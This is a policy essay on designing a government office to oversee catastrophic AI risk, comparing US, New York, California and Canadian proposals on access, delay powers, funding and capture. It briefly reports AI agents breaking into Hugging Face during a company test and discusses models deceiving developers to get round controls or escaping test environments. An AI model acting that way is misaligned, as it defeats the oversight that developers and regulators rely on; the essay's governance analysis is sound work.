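The network can spread testing methods, but it cannot require its members to share models with each other. Britain and the United States also had a separate agreement to share research and testing, but the White House still asked companies not to give British testers their newest models. In November Burnham offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. The institute may have nothing to tell them about the newest models unless the same American companies and officials allow it access.

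## Designing an office for catastrophic AI risk

A founder can start from several existing designs. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Anthropic privately circulated its own draft bill in Congress until Politico published it in October 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* created an office inside the state's financial regulator. California's 2025 law on advanced models gave similar work to the state's emergency services office. Canada's government proposed an AI and Data Commissioner in 2022, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

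| Design | Host | How the government gets evidence | When it can stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department | Code, training data and the model itself, on request | The developer refuses to take part | Introduced in 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Evaluators whom companies pay | A court agrees | Under revision |
| New York | Financial regulator | Written reports from developers | The developer has not filed or paid | In force from January 2027 |
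| Canada | Industry ministry | Records and audits, on the minister's order | The minister sees a serious risk of imminent harm | Lapsed in 2025 |

### The remit and the threshold for catastrophe

A broad remit attracts more supporters but makes it harder to decide what to leave out. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill covers loss of control and weapons, but also serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. Specialists who can test whether a model helps to make a virus know little about wages, which ministers would probably ask about first. An office for catastrophic risk could begin with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on essential services, and loss of human control. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which Quartz (2026) described, also lists AI that speeds up AI development, which an office could treat as part of loss of control.

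New York's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. California uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and Anthropic's draft borrowed the figures. These thresholds are low for a catastrophe, since a bad factory explosion could exceed them, but far too high for deciding what companies must report.

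Older offices such as the US Chemical Safety Board could learn from disasters that had already happened. An AI office may never see the event it exists to prevent, so it has to learn from near misses. It therefore needs more power to demand reports than older offices do, though not necessarily more power to forbid anything.

New York's law is weak on this point because a developer must report loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the House bill by Obernolte and Trahan, now called the FRONTIER Act, would count loss of control even without any harm.

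A founder could set a low threshold for reports, such as any escape from a test environment, and a high one for stopping a model. Reports should arrive quickly. New York allows 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days, according to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The risk is that a small staff would get so many trivial reports that it would stop reading them.

### The host

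The US Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have supercomputers, secure rooms and staff with security clearance. It could start testing sooner than a new body could, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would give it only 90 days to start. But the department also develops AI for its own research, and it inherited the job of promoting nuclear energy, which Congress took away from the safety regulator in 1975. A founder who chose the department would need to keep the testers separate from the people building models.

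A financial regulator is a less obvious host, but its staff are used to examining powerful firms confidentially and charging them for it. Narayan (2026) adds in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that financial regulators already have a platform that states could use to share reports on AI securely.

Technical expertise is harder to borrow. New York announced its office's first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. His background is better suited to an office that reads companies' reports than to one that tests their models.

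California's choice of an emergency services office has a similar weakness. The office can take urgent calls at any hour, but few of its staff can judge whether a company's account of its model is plausible. The state nearly created a specialised body, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

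Canada's commissioner would have been the least independent. The industry minister, who also promoted Canadian AI, could have chosen a senior ministry official for the post or left it empty. Critics objected, and the government later proposed to strengthen the role.

In most countries, the national cybersecurity agency is probably the best host for the office. It has secure premises and handles incidents at all hours, and nobody judges it by the growth of the AI industry. Its connections with the intelligence services are a drawback, because those services may prefer to exploit a weakness that the office would want to fix. The office should therefore have its own head and be allowed to write directly to the prime minister.

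### Access to models before release

An AI office needs more power to demand access than any of the older guardians of future generations had, because the companies it examines hold the models and the records of how those models behave. A guardian of future generations can learn most of what it needs from bills, budgets and public plans.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill gives the government the most access. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. A developer that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated could release the model whatever the test results.

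The bill's sponsors argued that the risks were growing "unchecked and underreported" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). At the time, the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China (Axios, *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, 2025). That objection is weaker against this bill than against a licensing scheme, because no model could fail the bill's test.

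If an office can demand model weights, the weights it collects could be stolen. A thief could run the models without their safeguards, and an office with weights from five companies would be an attractive target. The office should normally test a model on the company's own computers, and ask for the weights only if it can't test the model properly there.

Anthropic's draft relies on private evaluators instead. They would register with the Commerce Department, and a company could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Private firms can probably hire specialists faster than a government. But the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering "the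 least bothersome audits" at the lowest price (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

The licensing that the House bill requires would exclude the worst evaluators, but a company could still choose the most lenient of the rest. It would be better for the office to assign the evaluator and collect the fee from the company.

A company can comply with an access requirement by handing over an unfinished version of a model on a Friday and releasing a different one on Monday. The law should therefore guarantee the office a minimum period, such as ten working days, with the version that the company intends to release. It should also cover models that a company uses only internally, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own test. New York requires large developers to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal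 use, normally every three months.

A country without a leading AI company has less leverage over developers. It can make access a condition of selling to its government, hospitals and banks, but a developer may decide that the market is not worth the trouble. A developer would find it harder to refuse if several countries set the same condition.

### The power to delay a model

Advice that the government must respond to suits decisions a later government can reverse, such as approving a motorway that is still unbuilt. But a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a reason to give an AI office, or a minister acting on its advice, more power than the Welsh commissioner has, but only for a short time.

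Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

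Anthropic had reason to fear unchecked government power. The export-control order against Mythos and Fable covered only foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone to be sure of complying, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly, as they can in cases involving dangerous workplaces, and accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

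The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with an advanced model may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take the model down first and let the company challenge the order afterwards.

The disagreement depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose, using invented figures, that suspending a model for ten days costs its developer and users £200 million, and a court's decision would come too late. If a justified order removes a 1% chance of a £100 billion catastrophe, it is worth £1 billion on average, so the benefits cover the costs if at least one order in five is justified. If it removes a 1% chance of a £2 billion accident instead, it is worth only £20 million, less than the suspension costs, and the government should wait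 for the court. The example shows why people who take catastrophic risk seriously accept more false alarms.

Canada's bill would have let the minister, without going to court first, order a company to stop using or offering a system. The House bill would also allow emergency orders, but with time limits. According to PolicyRisk, a provisional order could last about 45 days and a final order generally up to 90, and the government could renew the final order.

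A founder could combine these ideas by letting the office suspend a model for 14 days, during which a court would have to hear any challenge. The suspension would then lapse unless a minister extended it to 90 days. For less urgent concerns, the company and the minister would each have ten days to answer the office in writing. In the United States, it may be safer for the office to make the finding and a cabinet secretary to issue the order, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* an office that cannot compel anyone has a better chance of keeping its legal protection.

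### Money, pay and recruitment

A few AI companies have far more political influence than most of the interests that a guardian offends. In October, Newsquawk (2026) carried a report that three senators from both parties had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. This influence is a reason to give the office less discretion, because companies can lobby over every decision left to it. The law should therefore set the amount of any fee, the length of each test, and which companies the rules cover.

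New York charges its office's entire cost to large developers in proportionate shares. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large, so a few firms will pay for the body that supervises them. General taxation seems safer for a small office, because its cost matters little in a national budget. A levy is more attractive if the office grows large enough for its cost to become significant.

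Offering competitive pay is harder than securing a budget, because even the British institute's top salaries are low for a leading AI researcher. Paying ten senior testers an extra £100,000 each would add £1 million a year before pension and tax costs, or 5% of a £20 million budget. Rules that tie specialists' pay to that of other officials are usually the main obstacle, so the founding law should exempt the office from them.

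Even well-paid specialists will leave. If they stay for two years on average, an office with 30 of them must replace 15 a year. Many recruits will come from the companies whose models the office tests. They should sell their shares in those companies and spend their first year testing other companies' models. The office should watch for testers who go easy on a company in the hope of working there next.

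### A law that can keep up with the technology

The British institute assessed Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, and by September the company had released Mythos 5.1. Legislatures take years to pass a law, so an AI office needs a different kind of power from older offices. It should be able to change its technical rules quickly, but not its purpose.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a resolution before it took effect. Anthropic's draft is even more rigid, because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or say what counts as a safe model. It would also override some state laws, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of the AI auditing organisation AVERI argued that a government that overrides state laws should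 at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time". New York gave its office the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Reversing the Hawley and Blumenthal procedure would work better. The office would publish a new threshold, which would take effect after 30 days unless parliament voted against it. The law should let the office change the thresholds and tests but not add new subjects, to stop it from gradually expanding its remit.

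The statute itself should set the head's term and the reporting dates, and provide for a right of access and a deputy who takes over automatically. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill specifies no head, staff or budget, and its programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Opponents could therefore close the programme by doing nothing. A periodic review without automatic closure would prevent this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related criticism of the House bill.

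### What the office can publish

When ministers ignore a guardian, its head can publish the advice and appeal to voters. An AI office often cannot do this, because its findings could help attackers. It should instead have the right to disclose that it gave a warning, when it did so, and whether anyone answered.

New York's office will receive incident reports in confidence, and the public cannot request them under the state's freedom of information law. From January 2028, the office must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymizes information about incidents. The report goes to the leaders of both parties in both houses, which is a sensible way to build support beyond the governor's party. But there are so few large developers that readers may guess which company an incident concerns, or the office may remove so much detail that the report is useless.

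Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing the criteria that determine which models the government reviews. An office could go further and publish an entry for each model within 30 days of its release. The entry would give the date the office received access, the subjects it tested, any serious concerns and whether the company had fixed them. A cross-party committee with security clearance could read the rest.

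With such a register, journalists and members of parliament can see when a company has released a model and no entry has appeared within a month, and can ask why. The office should also list every time a company refuses it access, since companies may care more about being listed than about a small fine.

### Preparing for the first change of government

The office should prepare for a hostile minister from the day it opens, because a reshuffle can bring one in long before an election. The head's term should not end within a year of a scheduled election, because the new government's first decision about the office may then be to leave the post empty. The head should also brief the main opposition parties twice a year, not only in the months before an election.

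Within the first few weeks, a new minister needs a reason to keep the office. The best reason is probably a service that people outside the government already use, such as a monthly briefing on AI-assisted attacks for hospitals, banks and electricity companies. The office could also prepare a short list of decisions that only the new minister can make, so the minister can claim some credit for the office's future work.

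If a minister wants to rename the office, its head should usually agree, as long as the staff, access and publication rules stay the same. A public fight over the old name would probably do more harm than the change, because it would associate the office with the previous government.

State offices face a different danger, because a federal law could take away the New York office's authority even if every governor supported the office. Anthropic's draft and the House bill would both override parts of the state's law, and President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's attorney general nevertheless announced a new enforcement unit in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A state office can preserve some of its value by sharing its methods and incident records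 with other states while it still can.

### Would it slow useful technology or serve the industry?

Some critics think a safety office would stop progress. In a comment on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a 2024 discussion of a model bill for a US AI agency, one reader likened the proposed agency to the American drug and nuclear regulators, which the reader believed had stopped most innovation in their fields. The White House argues more moderately that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation.

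The comparison with drug regulation is a fair warning about offices that must approve every product. An office that had ten working days for each test, after which the company could release the model unless the office acted, would cause much less delay. Even a short delay can hurt people, since a better model might help doctors or researchers from its first day. The harm would become serious if the office could restart the ten days whenever it wanted more information, so the law should allow at most one extension.

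The opposite worry is that the industry would capture the office. The Foundation for American Innovation supports licensed private auditors because they draw on the expertise of the industry's specialists and the competition among them. Others worry about this closeness to the industry, since auditors and government testers may depend on AI companies for fees, future jobs and access. The House bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the auditors remained independent.

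Rules can also help large companies by burdening smaller rivals. New York's strictest duties exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which reduces this problem but also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Basing the duties on what a model can do, rather than on its developer's revenue, would better close that gap.

The remedies for delay conflict with the remedies for capture. A short deadline protects companies from a slow office, but it also lets them benefit from a rushed test. Capture seems the greater danger for a small office that can suspend a model for only two weeks, because the office has few ways to delay the industry and depends on it for nearly all its information.

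### A specification for a mid-sized country

Suppose a country of 20 million people has no leading AI company and wants its own office. The British institute is the best source of figures. Before its budget increase in October 2026, it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It had tested more than 30 models in roughly its first two years, or about 15 a year.

The country needs perhaps 30 technical staff, with ten each working on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A much smaller team could lose its main expertise if two people left. Britain spent about £660,000 per technical employee, including computing, support staff and outside research. At that rate, 30 would cost £19.8 million. The same spending came to about 96p for each of Britain's 69 million people, which would be about £19 million for a country of 20 million. A budget of £20 million ($26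 million at $1.30 to the pound) is therefore reasonable, and is more than twice the American centre's yearly appropriation.

Britain's 100 technical staff tested 15 models a year, which works out to about 6.7 staff-years per model, including research between tests. At that rate, 30 people could test 4.5 models a year. The office could instead do three full tests and six shorter checks, if each check took a quarter of the work of a full test. Three full tests would not cover all the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026, so the office would need to choose carefully which models to test fully and borrow results from other institutes.

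| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Remit | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on essential services, loss of control |
| Host | The national cybersecurity agency's premises, with a separate head and budget |
| Legal basis | A statute, with a review every five years and no automatic closure |
| Head | One six-year term, with a deputy who takes over any vacancy |
| Staff | 40, of whom 30 are technical |
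| Budget | £20 million a year from taxation, settled for five years |
| Tests | Three full tests and six short checks a year |
| Access | Ten working days before release, as a condition of sale to public bodies and essential services |
| Power to delay | 14 days, which a minister can extend to 90, with prompt court review |
| Incident reports | From companies within 72 hours |
| Test register | An entry within 30 days of each model's release |
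| Reports to parliament | 31 March and 30 September |
| Government's replies | 31 May and 30 November |

The most important assumption is that companies will provide their models before release. If they refuse, or the US government tells them to refuse, the office can test only models that are already released, and its power to delay a release is of little use. It should then do fewer full tests and use the time for incidents and joint work with other countries. The founder should try to agree on access with at least two leading developers before hiring all 30 specialists.

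The other important assumption is that a test will take about as much work as it has in Britain. The work could grow as models show less of their reasoning. If each model took twice the work, the same staff could manage only one full test and five short checks a year. Keeping the original programme would then take about 60 technical staff and, at British rates, £40 million a year. Better automated testing could instead lower the cost, so the founder should compare the hours spent on each test with this estimate after the first year, before setting the budget for the next four.
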